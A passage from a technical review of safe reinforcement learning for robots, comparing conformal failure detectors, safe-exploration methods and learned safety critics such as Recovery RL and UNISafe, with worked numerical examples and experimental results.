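Probably by mistake, the paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would measure drops below the average. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h · s(t), where h is the 95% quantile of the D_j values. Since D_j reduces a whole run to one number, the ranking argument applies to the whole run, not to each step separately.

Xu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They also changed the conditions by moving the camera, crumpling the towel, adding a blue spatula, or using a green towel the robot had never seen. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing would get 50%. With the best score for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on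 the robot.

Those averages somewhat overstate how well the detector would do on a new task, because nobody knows in advance which score will work best there. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% can also miss many failures. If exactly 5% of successful runs triggered an alarm, it would catch only 57% of failures. The new logpZO score was the most consistent, ranking first in 7 of 12 comparisons on the robot and in 9 or 10 of 16 in simulation (the paper gives both numbers).

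A comparison using STAC, an earlier detector, shows the effect of the threshold more directly. STAC measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree and normally uses a constant threshold. In a simulated task where the robot puts a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC raised its alarms at step 352 on average. With a time-varying threshold, the average alarm came at step 119, and an accuracy score that gives more weight to the rarer outcome rose from 0.38 to 0.76. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy fell in three of them. When the camera moved while the robot was placing a can in a bin, accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

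In the robot tests, the researchers calibrated the width of the band on only 12 to 23 successful runs. Five of the eight configurations had fewer than 19, which is too few for any finite threshold to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate, although the paper lists 5% as its setting throughout. The simulated tests had 70 to 693 runs for this step.

Changed conditions caused a larger problem. When the researchers calibrated the robot's threshold under familiar conditions and then changed the towel or the scene, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The new successes came from different conditions from the calibration runs, so the ranking argument no longer applied. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these runs were slow or jerky and may have warranted an alarm. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect them while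 the robot runs without a reliable detector.

### Adjusting the margin from observed errors

Cao and Bansal deal with changed conditions by recalibrating during the run. Their robot has a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next camera images. When the images arrive, the program computes their actual description and measures its distance from the prediction. Like the best fault detector in *OOD-RL-Bench*, this check comes too late to stop the action just taken, but it can make the filter stricter about the next one.

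The program keeps a list of past prediction errors and uses the conformal rule to choose a radius that covers most of them. It then finds the lowest safety value among all descriptions within that radius of the next prediction. If that value is at or below the cut-off, a backup policy takes over. The filter therefore interferes little while the predictions are accurate and more as they get worse.

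After each step, the program updates the share of errors α_t that it lets the radius leave out:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target share of errors that exceed the radius, λ sets how fast α_t adjusts, and err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The experiments used an α of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05, so each error beyond the radius lowered α_t by 0.04, which widened the next radius, and any other step raised α_t by 0.01. These changes cancel when one error in five exceeds the radius, so the share settles near 20% over a long run.

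This adjustment doesn't need exchangeability, so it still works when the filter changes which states the robot visits. However, the method also caps the radius, because a very large one would include descriptions of impossible scenes. The program sets the cap from recorded runs, and this step does assume that new runs resemble the old ones. With the settings for the simulated arm, the full theorem states that in at least 95% of runs, the share of steps with an error beyond the radius is at most

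0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The bound also concerns prediction errors, not accidents, and a single bad prediction at the wrong moment can be enough for a crash.

In a test much like the warehouse's wet floor, a simulated car learned to drive on a normal surface and then entered a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble barely changed, because they all made similar wrong predictions. The prediction error rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away from an obstacle that the car had hit under the older filters.

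A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented. In normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the strongest competitor prevented half as many failures as the new method. The experiments took 480 runs, with 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes for each condition.

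The extra caution has drawbacks. In simulation, more runs ended without either success or failure, partly because the ordinary policy couldn't resume the task after an intervention. The calculation took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as for the other filters. The main drawback is that the method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the warehouse robot first touches the wet floor at full speed, the warning may come too late to stop it.

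### Growing the region from a safe start

Even a calibrated threshold gives the agent no information about what happens outside its data. To extend the permitted region, the agent has to try something new, which is only reasonable if it can first rule out serious harm.

Suppose the engineers want the warehouse robot to take a corner faster. It drifts sideways as it turns, and would hit a rack if it drifted more than 10 cm. The engineers know that 1 metre per second is safe, that each measurement of drift is accurate to within 1 cm, and that drift rises by at most 20 cm for each extra metre per second. After every trial, the robot calculates the highest speed at which its worst-case drift is within 10 cm, and tries that speed next.

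| Speed (m/s) | Measured drift | Worst case at this speed | Highest speed now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4 cm | 5 cm | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 5 cm | 6 cm | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | 7 cm | 8 cm | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | 8 cm | 9 cm | 1.60 |

After the first trial, the robot has 5 cm to spare, so it can increase its speed by 5/20 = 0.25 metres per second. The robot runs each trial at the edge of the permitted region, because another trial at 1 metre per second would provide little information about higher speeds. The speed increases get smaller as the drift approaches the limit, and the robot stops once the measured drift reaches 9 cm, because the true drift could then be at the 10 cm limit.

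All of this depends on the assumed limit of 20 cm. If the floor becomes slippery above a certain speed, drift could jump by more than that, and the robot would hit the rack while following the rule correctly. The robot also can't reach a higher range of safe speeds if the speeds just below it are unsafe.

### Expanding a set of states

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for enlarging the permitted region using a learned model. It defines safety as the ability to return to a resting point, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The states from which a policy returns to that point form its region of attraction. The method starts with a policy that works close to the resting point and tries to enlarge this region.

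A Gaussian process models the system and gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows farther away. With a suitable multiplier β, there is a high probability that the true outcome lies within βσ of the prediction for every input.

A Lyapunov function v assigns an energy to each state. If the energy falls at every step under a given policy, that policy brings the system back to the resting point. The program checks this on a grid of states x, using the highest energy u(x) that the model considers possible at the next step:

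u(x) < v(x) − Lτ

The term Lτ is a safety margin for states between the grid points. It multiplies the distance τ from a state to its grid point by L, a bound on how quickly the change in energy can vary. The program finds the largest region in which every grid point passes. Among the states in this region and the actions whose worst outcome stays inside it, the agent looks for the pair with the widest prediction interval. It tries that action, updates the model and repeats the calculation.

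Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no trial leaves the true region. They also prove that the estimated region eventually grows at least as large as that of an idealised learner with nearly exact knowledge of the system within its safe set. The proof assumes a given Lyapunov function, a system without random disturbances, and an initial physical model whose errors are smooth, with a known bound. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region to take a measurement.

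In a simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the researchers set β to 2 by hand because the theoretical value was too cautious. With this setting, the stated probability applies to each state separately, not to all of them together. The grid also limits the method to small systems because the number of points multiplies with every added dimension, as it does with bins for visit counts.

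### Expanding a set of policies

ActSafe avoids the grid by judging whole policies. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, start from at least one policy whose expected cost is within the limit d. They also learn a model with an error bound and treat every system f within that bound as plausible. In the practical version, a new policy π is allowed if

max over plausible f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

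where J_c is the expected total cost of a run. As more data narrows the range of plausible systems, the worst case improves and more policies qualify.

For a fixed number of runs, the agent ignores the task's reward and picks the allowed policy that passes through the most uncertain states and actions. It then switches to maximising reward. This early exploration matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to reach it.

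The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within d in every run during learning. After enough runs, the agent also finds a policy within ε of the best one it could reach through a given number of expansions. The assumptions include a continuous system with Gaussian noise and a known bound on the system's complexity. The theorem requires a very large number of runs, which grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the length of a run. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the number of runs by at least 64.

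Far fewer runs were enough in practice. On two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored for ten runs without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke the limits, which suggests that the worst-case check kept ActSafe safe. ActSafe's caution also led to a lower final reward than the unsafe methods.

ActSafe then applied the idea to robots that navigate from camera images, with an ensemble of neural networks as the model. An untrained network can't certify any policy as safe, so the agent began by collecting data for 200,000 steps without safety enforcement. That is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it amounts to 200 full runs in which accidents could happen. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the cost limit much less than earlier methods, but got slightly less reward than the best of them.

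This version also replaces the exact worst case with a penalty, adding λσ to the cost of each step, where σ is the ensemble's disagreement. The theory behind the penalty requires a suitable λ, but the researchers chose it by tuning. How far the permitted region extends therefore still depends on a value set by hand.

### Checking a sample of plausible models

Searching all plausible systems for the worst one is usually impractical. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw M random systems from a Gaussian process and require the policy to be safe in every one of them:

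J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

As data arrives, the program clips each sampled system to the current error bounds. The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real system and the closest sample. If p is the probability that one random draw is close enough to the real system, then all M draws miss with probability (1 − p)^M. To keep this at or below δ, the designer needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

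With p = 1% and δ = 5%, that means 299 samples. However, p shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, and "close enough" is a demanding requirement. The margin is

Δ = ζ √d_x T² C_max / σ_w

where ζ is the largest allowed difference between the sample and the real system, d_x is the number of state variables, C_max is the highest cost per step, and σ_w is the size of the random noise. For a run of 100 steps with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a sample that matches the real system to within 0.000005 everywhere.

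The experiments used 30 samples. To reach the theorem's 95% confidence with that many, each sample would need a 9.5% chance of being close enough, which seems unlikely for most systems. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the number of samples can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice.

Their method also explores differently from ActSafe. It maximises reward from the start but requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the requirement has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent stops exploring. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, this approach found a good policy sooner than ActSafe's separate exploration phase did.

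The theorems guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every run and exploration ends after a finite number of runs. The final policy is then nearly as good as the best one the agent can reach through a continuous path of safe policies. This same restriction keeps the warehouse robot from crossing a gap between safe speeds. The assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, but the starting policy must be safe, with some margin, for every system that is possible under the initial model.

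In the simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within its limits, while a version that checked only the average prediction did not. The main tests drew fresh randomness at every step, which the theory doesn't cover, instead of following one sampled system through a run. In a comparison on the same tasks, the version that the theory covers had no violations either.

The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy and used them to train five neural networks. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the safety limit allowed light contact with the tyres. Over 75 further runs, repeated with three random seeds, the car earned more reward than the initial policy and its average cost stayed within the limit. Its costs were higher when it relied on the networks' average cost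 estimate. The theorems don't apply to the neural-network version.

The researchers switch off the exploration requirement while the networks learn from the fixed log, because the agent should stay close to its data at that stage. They note that a designer could also discourage exploration by reversing the requirement, so that it sets a maximum amount of uncertainty instead of a minimum. That maximum would be a support limit over a whole run.

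## How do separate classifiers of unsafe behaviour work?

Safety critics learn to predict harm from examples of failure, which support limits don't use.

### From a classifier to a safety critic

The simplest design is a classifier that judges one state at a time. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train one on labelled camera images. A network compresses each image into a list of numbers z, and a second network gives z a score ℓ(z). Training minimises

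average of [δ − ℓ(z)]⁺ over safe images + average of [δ + ℓ(z)]⁺ over unsafe images

where δ is a small margin and [x]⁺ again sets negative values to 0. This pushes the scores of safe images above zero and those of unsafe images below it. In-distribution barrier functions use the same kind of loss with artificial negative examples, whereas these are real failures.

This kind of classifier recognises a failure only once it is visible, which is usually too late. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. On a recorded run of 28 steps, the classifier flagged only the last image, in which the red blocks had fallen. A safety critic trained using the same classifier flagged step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

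### Two recursions

The critic gives an earlier warning because training carries each failure back to the steps before it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use the update

Q(s, a) ← c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · average of Q(s′, a′)

where c(s) is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. The average runs over the possible next states and the actions the policy might take there. A violation ends the run, so Q always lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, it is the probability that the run will end in a violation.

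A smaller γ shortens the warning. Suppose the warehouse robot is certain to hit a rack in 20 steps if it follows its policy. Q is then 0.82 with γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 with γ = 0.9. If the limit is 0.2, the critic with γ = 0.9 flags the danger only 15 steps before the impact, which is too late if the robot needs 18 steps to stop.

The critic's estimate for an action also depends on the policy that chooses the actions that follow. If the training data comes from an unskilled driver, even a cautious move looks dangerous, because a crash often follows it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs by a policy that already avoids the actions the critic rejects.

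Nakamura and colleagues use a recursion from control engineering, where it belongs to a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)}

V is the smallest safety margin the agent will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. The barrier function by Tayal and colleagues uses the same update with a known margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. Here, a learned classifier can supply the margin ℓ instead, so the method also covers failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from a bag.

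The two recursions can give conflicting results. Suppose a robot is heading for a rack and could still stop 30 cm short, but its policy brakes only 80% of the time and otherwise crashes. The failure probability is 20%, yet the worst future margin is 30 cm because the robot can still stop. The margin is more useful for a filter that can apply the brakes itself, while the probability is more useful if the policy will keep driving without help.

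When the model predicts several possible next states, Nakamura and colleagues average V over them, which can hide a rare failure. If braking leaves a margin of 30 cm in 99 cases out of 100 and otherwise ends in a skid with a margin of −50 cm, the average is still about 29 cm, so the critic rates braking as safe. They suggest using the worst of several sampled outcomes as a more cautious alternative.

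### What happens after a flag

A critic only produces a number, so the designer has to decide what the system does when that number indicates danger. Srinivasan and colleagues remove every action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit and choose among the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. This fails in a state where every action exceeds the limit. Barrier filters instead substitute the closest action that passes the safety check, which interferes less but helps only if such an action exists. Other systems hand control to a separate policy that only steers away from danger.

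Designers can also penalise risk during training. The agent maximises its reward minus λQ, where λ sets how heavily risk is penalised. Many algorithms adjust λ during training, raising it while the estimated risk is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. The agent needs no extra program once training ends, but nothing stops it from taking a dangerous action, and early in training λ may be far too low.

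### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a task policy to pursue reward and a recovery policy to minimise the critic's risk estimate. If the estimate for an action proposed by the task policy exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The paper compared this approach with penalising risk.

The critic learned about accidents before the agent started its task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at various points and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm picks out one block from a group, they guided the arm to the block and added random movements to make toppling likely. They normally used 20,000 steps of this data for the block task, but 1,000 were enough for good results. The method did much worse without this initial training.

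When the recovery policy steps in, the program trains the task policy as if its own proposed action had been carried out. Otherwise the task policy would never learn that this action leads to an interruption, and would keep proposing it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was about three times as high, although each method had only three training runs. Most of the competing methods used the same critic and the same accident data, so the advantage probably came from handing control to the recovery policy rather than from better detection.

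In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the recovery policy failed to escape. The researchers suggest the system could call a human at that point. They left formal guarantees to future work.

### Advantage-based intervention

A fixed limit on risk can increase the risk when danger is already high. Suppose a skidding robot has a 30% chance of crashing if it brakes and a 15% chance if it steers. If the limit is 10% and the backup policy always brakes, the filter rejects steering and the robot brakes, which doubles its chance of crashing.

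Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this by comparing each action with what the backup policy μ would do. The filter intervenes only if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where Q estimates the probability of failure if μ takes over after the action, and η is the extra risk the designer will accept. In the example, the difference for steering is −15 percentage points, so the filter allows it.

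The learning algorithm treats every intervention as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. Because the agent loses all later reward, it learns to avoid interventions, and the engineers can remove the filter after training. MOReL's HALT state is similar, but it is triggered by a lack of data rather than by estimated danger.

The guarantee has one part for safety and one for reward. If the critic meets a condition that prevents it from understating the backup policy's risk, the trained policy satisfies

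probability of failure ≤ Q(start, μ) + η / (1 − γ) + ε

reward lost ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

The probability of failure is discounted, so later failures count for less. ε measures how far the learning algorithm falls short of the best possible result, and P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger the filter. Apart from η and ε, the agent is as safe as the critic's estimate for the backup policy. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state, and it needn't perform the task well.

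Even small values of these terms can raise the bound substantially. With γ = 0.99, accepting an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points per action adds as much as 10 percentage points to the bound. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total can reach 100. Falling short of the best total by 0.1 is then an extremely good result for an algorithm, but it adds another 10 percentage points. In simulated robot tasks, the method had far fewer unsafe training runs than the standard algorithms it was compared with, and the final policy worked well without the filter.

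### Filters that imagine the future

In Recovery RL, the critic kept learning while the agent acted in its environment. Nakamura and colleagues instead train their critic and its safety policy on imagined runs inside a world model like the one Cao and Bansal use, so this stage causes no further accidents. When the robot acts, the program predicts the result of the proposed action, and the safety policy takes over if the predicted state's V is at or below a cut-off.

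The researchers checked the critic against a known answer using a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The critic received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a critic given the car's exact position. The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller could have done so.

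The block-lifting experiment compared this critic with one based on failure probability. Both used the same world model and classifier, and each filter was run 50 times.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure probability, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure probability, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Worst future margin | 80% | 20% | 0% |

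The arm knocked over a block in 14, 11 and 10 runs with the three filters, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The filters differed more clearly in whether they let the arm finish its task. With the margin filter, the arm finished every run in which it didn't knock anything over, whereas the stricter probability filter usually stopped it from doing anything useful.

The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and labelled the visible spills by hand. A deliberately poor policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. With so few runs, the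 poor policy's true spill rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%.

The filter still worked when the bag had a different colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image model recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

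Gaps in the data can make the critic too cautious or not cautious enough. When the world model's training data included no right turns by the simulated car, the critic rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. In the example from Seo and colleagues, the predicted car jumped out of an unfamiliar region, which made a dangerous drive look harmless.

### Where the examples of failure come from

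Unlike a support limit, a safety critic generally needs labelled failures or a rule that identifies unsafe states. Nakamura and colleagues say their world model needs some unsafe data, because the filter can prevent only outcomes that the model can predict.

Simulation is the easiest way to collect examples of failures, if the simulator reproduces them accurately. Srinivasan and colleagues propose an initial training stage where failures do little damage, for instance with the robot moving slowly or a person nearby. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused accidents. That is acceptable when the task involves plastic blocks, but not when it involves patients, and deliberate accidents may not resemble those that happen in use.

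Failures are rare, which makes a classifier's accuracy hard to judge. If 1% of actions are harmful, a classifier that permits every action is right 99% of the time, so it is better judged by the share of harmful actions it misses. Measuring that share precisely takes many harmful examples. If a classifier misses 2 of 100 harmful test actions, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

### How an optimiser finds the errors

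Even a classifier that misses few harmful actions gives limited protection when a planner searches for the best action. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 candidate actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier misses 2% of the harmful ones. Two harmful actions pass, along with all 9,900 harmless ones if there are no false alarms. An agent that chose among these at random would pick a harmful one about once in 5,000 decisions. But a planner takes the action with the highest score, so it will choose a harmful one whenever one of those two scores highest.

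Harmful actions often score highest when the reward omits the harm. For example, the warehouse robot saves time by taking the loading-bay corner at full speed. If all 100 harmful actions score higher than every harmless one, and the classifier misses each independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000. Confirming that rate would require testing about 30,000 harmful actions without a miss.

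Conformal calibration can bound the miss rate for harmful actions that resemble a random draw from the calibration examples, but this doesn't solve the problem because the planner's choice is not a random draw. Considering more candidates makes the problem worse, because the classifier misses more harmful actions, any of which could get the highest score.

An optimiser can exploit errors in a support model in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates lie outside the data and the support model wrongly admits 1% of them, or ten. Every action has a true value of 50. The value estimates are within 1 of the truth for supported actions, but the errors for unsupported ones are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Each of the ten then has a 45% chance of an estimate above 51, which no supported action can reach. If the errors are independent, the planner picks an unsupported action 99.7%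 of the time. That action may be harmless, but the planner chose it because of an error.

The recovery policy in Recovery RL looks for the action the critic rates least risky, so it favours actions whose risk the critic understates. In the block tasks, recovery by planning with a learned model worked much better than a policy trained directly against the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning is less affected by the critic's errors.

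### Pessimistic critics

One defence is to make the critic pessimistic about actions that are missing from the data. The conservative barrier function by Tabbara and Sibai does this by adding a term to the training loss of an ordinary barrier function B:

w · average over safe states of τ ln Σ exp(B(x′ᵥ) / τ)

The sum runs over randomly sampled actions v, x′ᵥ is the state a learned model predicts after each action, and w and τ are settings. For small τ, the expression is close to the largest B among those predicted states. Training therefore mainly lowers the highest safety scores, which an optimiser would be most likely to exploit. For states in the log, the other parts of the loss keep the scores consistent with their labels.

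In navigation from camera images, the conservative barrier prevented more collisions than the same barrier without this term (the ordinary barrier). Two controllers that imitated the log collided in 29% of runs on average without a filter, 11% with the ordinary barrier and 0% with the conservative one. They reached the goal in 95%, 73% and 90% of runs, respectively. On the swimming robot, the conservative barrier lowered the average normalised cost, while the ordinary one raised it from 1.49 to 2.34. When the navigation task supplied exact positions instead of images, both barriers prevented every collision.

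*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism while training the policy. The method labels each logged action with the largest discounted cost in the steps that followed, and trains a classifier on those labels. A generative model then produces variations on the logged actions. If the classifier marks a variation as unsafe or out-of-distribution, training lowers its estimated reward and raises its estimated cost. The method thus combines a hazard classifier with a support limit. The paper reports better safety than earlier methods on standard tests.

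Those labels describe what the logged driver went on to do, not what was still possible. If an action left the driver time to brake but the driver crashed anyway, the action still gets a bad label. Logs that end just before impact, like those Xue and colleagues describe, cause the opposite error, because actions that led to the unrecorded crash are labelled safe.

### A critic with a limited horizon

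*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic without the recursion. The critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. Its training labels come directly from recorded runs, so an error in one estimate doesn't carry over into the training target for another. But the critic doesn't predict anything beyond those H steps.

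As the robot improves, it falls less often, so a critic trained mostly on recent runs would gradually get worse at recognizing falls. The program therefore stores unsafe examples separately and includes a fixed share of them in every round of training. It also trains an ensemble of critics and bases its estimate on those that predict a higher risk.

If a proposed action u₀ would lower the safety score too much, a formula corrects it:

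u = u₀ + a · [b − a·u₀]⁺ / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here, a is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest, b is the level that a·u should reach, σ is the disagreement within the ensemble, and λ is a setting. The calculation is quick enough to run at every training step. An extra term in the policy's training loss penalises differences between the proposed and corrected actions, so the policy learns to need fewer corrections.

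The σ in the denominator weakens the correction when the critics disagree. Suppose the action is a single number, a and λ are both 1, and u₀ falls short by 0.2. The filter adds the full 0.2 if the critics agree, but only 0.1 if σ is 1. A support limit instead becomes stricter where data is scarce. Ju and colleagues' pessimistic estimate partly offsets the weaker correction, because disagreement can also make the filter intervene sooner.

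They tested the method in simulation, with random errors in the robot's actions and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. It kept the robot upright more often than ordinary training did, with or without a learned barrier function. The advantage was largest when disturbances were frequent. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced rewards and sometimes led to more failures.

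### Exact and learned critics

With an exact critic, safety need not reduce the reward the agent can eventually earn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, studies a perfect filter, which permits exactly those actions that keep the agent inside the largest control-invariant set without failures. The paper proves that an agent that starts in this set never fails, even during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that would normally converge still converges with the filter on, and the best policy it can learn earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't change, so the guarantee could fail if, for example, a pipe started leaking in the warehouse.

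Exact calculation on a grid is practical for up to about six continuous state variables, but Oh and colleagues' test environment supplied more than 40 measurements, so they trained a neural critic instead. The critic reduced violations compared with two standard algorithms but did not eliminate them.

Under Wagener and colleagues' theorem, a strict guarantee tolerates very little error in the critic. If a critic meets their condition exactly, an approximation of it that is off by at most δ can raise the bound on failure by as much as (1 + γ)δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 percentage points can add about 20 points, and an error of half a point can make the bound useless. Because δ is the largest error at any state and action, including those the data never covered, a low average error on test data doesn't show that δ is small. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter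 has no formal assurance either, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong.

Oh and colleagues recovered a strict guarantee by checking actions without relying on the critic's estimate. Before each action, a second filter simulated that action followed by a learned fallback policy, and permitted the action only if the simulated car came safely to a stop. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A poor fallback policy would make it intervene more often, but wouldn't make it permit an action that led to a crash. The method needs an accurate simulator and a state in which the agent can safely remain, so it suits a car, which can stop and wait, better than a hopping robot, which can't do so in mid-air.

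## Which approach prevents more failures in direct tests?

A fair comparison would test a support limit and a failure classifier on the same robot with the same data. Seo and colleagues come close by testing a classifier, a filter trained only on successes, and a classifier combined with a support limit. The combination prevented the most failures but left more tasks unfinished. Other studies compare detectors that only raise an alarm, which usually work better when trained on examples of failure.

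### Counting uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe, by Seo and colleagues, extends Nakamura and colleagues' filter. It supplements the world model's summary of the camera images, z, with a number, u, that measures how uncertain the model is about its latest prediction.

To calculate u, an ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next z, and each network gives both a most likely value and a spread. The program then computes

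u = entropy of the pooled predictions − average entropy of the separate predictions

The subtraction is meant to leave only epistemic uncertainty. For a familiar but noisy movement, all the networks should predict the same wide spread, which makes the two terms equal and u zero. When the networks make confident but different predictions, the pooled prediction is much wider than any single one, so u is large.

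The safety margin then becomes

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's score, ε is the support threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose that κ and ε are both 1. A state with a safe classifier score of 0.4 gets a margin of −0.3 if u is 1.3, so it counts as a failure. The critic's training carries this value back to earlier steps, just as it does for a collision. The robot therefore avoids actions that would later force it out of its data, as it would with a Lyapunov density model.

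### Pulling out the middle block

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The training data came from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs of the arm's own policy. The researchers then ran that policy from 1,000 random starting positions with each filter.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
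|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure classifier alone | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Classifier and uncertainty limit (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Classifier and plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| Classifier and density limit | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |

With 1,000 runs per filter, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points in the failure rates, so the 2-point gap between the classifier alone and the filter trained only on successes isn't good evidence that either is better. That comparison is also confounded because the success-only filter learned from 1,500 runs and the classifier from 3,000. The 10-point gap between the classifier alone and UNISafe is too large to be due to the choice of starting positions, although retraining the filters might change it.

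UNISafe replaced about five times as many actions as the classifier alone did. Its failure rate was 10 percentage points lower, but its share of unfinished tasks was 7 points higher and its success rate 4 points higher (figures are rounded). On balance, most of the avoided failures became unfinished tasks, which is worthwhile if the arm can wait for help and a broken block is expensive.

Plain ensemble variance had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The difference in failures is also small enough to be due to chance. Separating epistemic uncertainty from random variation therefore reduced needless interruptions, but there was no sign in this test that it reduced failures.

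No filter that used only the uncertainty limit was tested on all 3,000 runs, so the results don't show how much of UNISafe's advantage would remain without the classifier.

Seo and colleagues also tried critics that were pessimistic about unfamiliar actions but had no explicit measure of uncertainty. With one of them, the arm failed in 33% of runs. The other replaced 55% of the actions, but the arm still failed in 41% of runs, the same rate as with no filter.

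The researchers repeated the test with a second policy, which imitated 200 safe runs, and with harder blocks that varied in size, weight and friction. The table gives the failure rate, followed by the share of unfinished tasks.

| Policy and blocks | No filter | Classifier alone | Successes only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, usual blocks | 41% / 1% | 30% / 1% | 28% / 1% | 20% / 8% |
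| Imitating policy, usual blocks | 44% / 4% | 51% / 7% | 38% / 12% | 15% / 28% |
| Original policy, harder blocks | 52% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 46% / 7% | 22% / 14% |
| Imitating policy, harder blocks | 58% / 25% | 62% / 20% | 53% / 18% | 31% / 31% |

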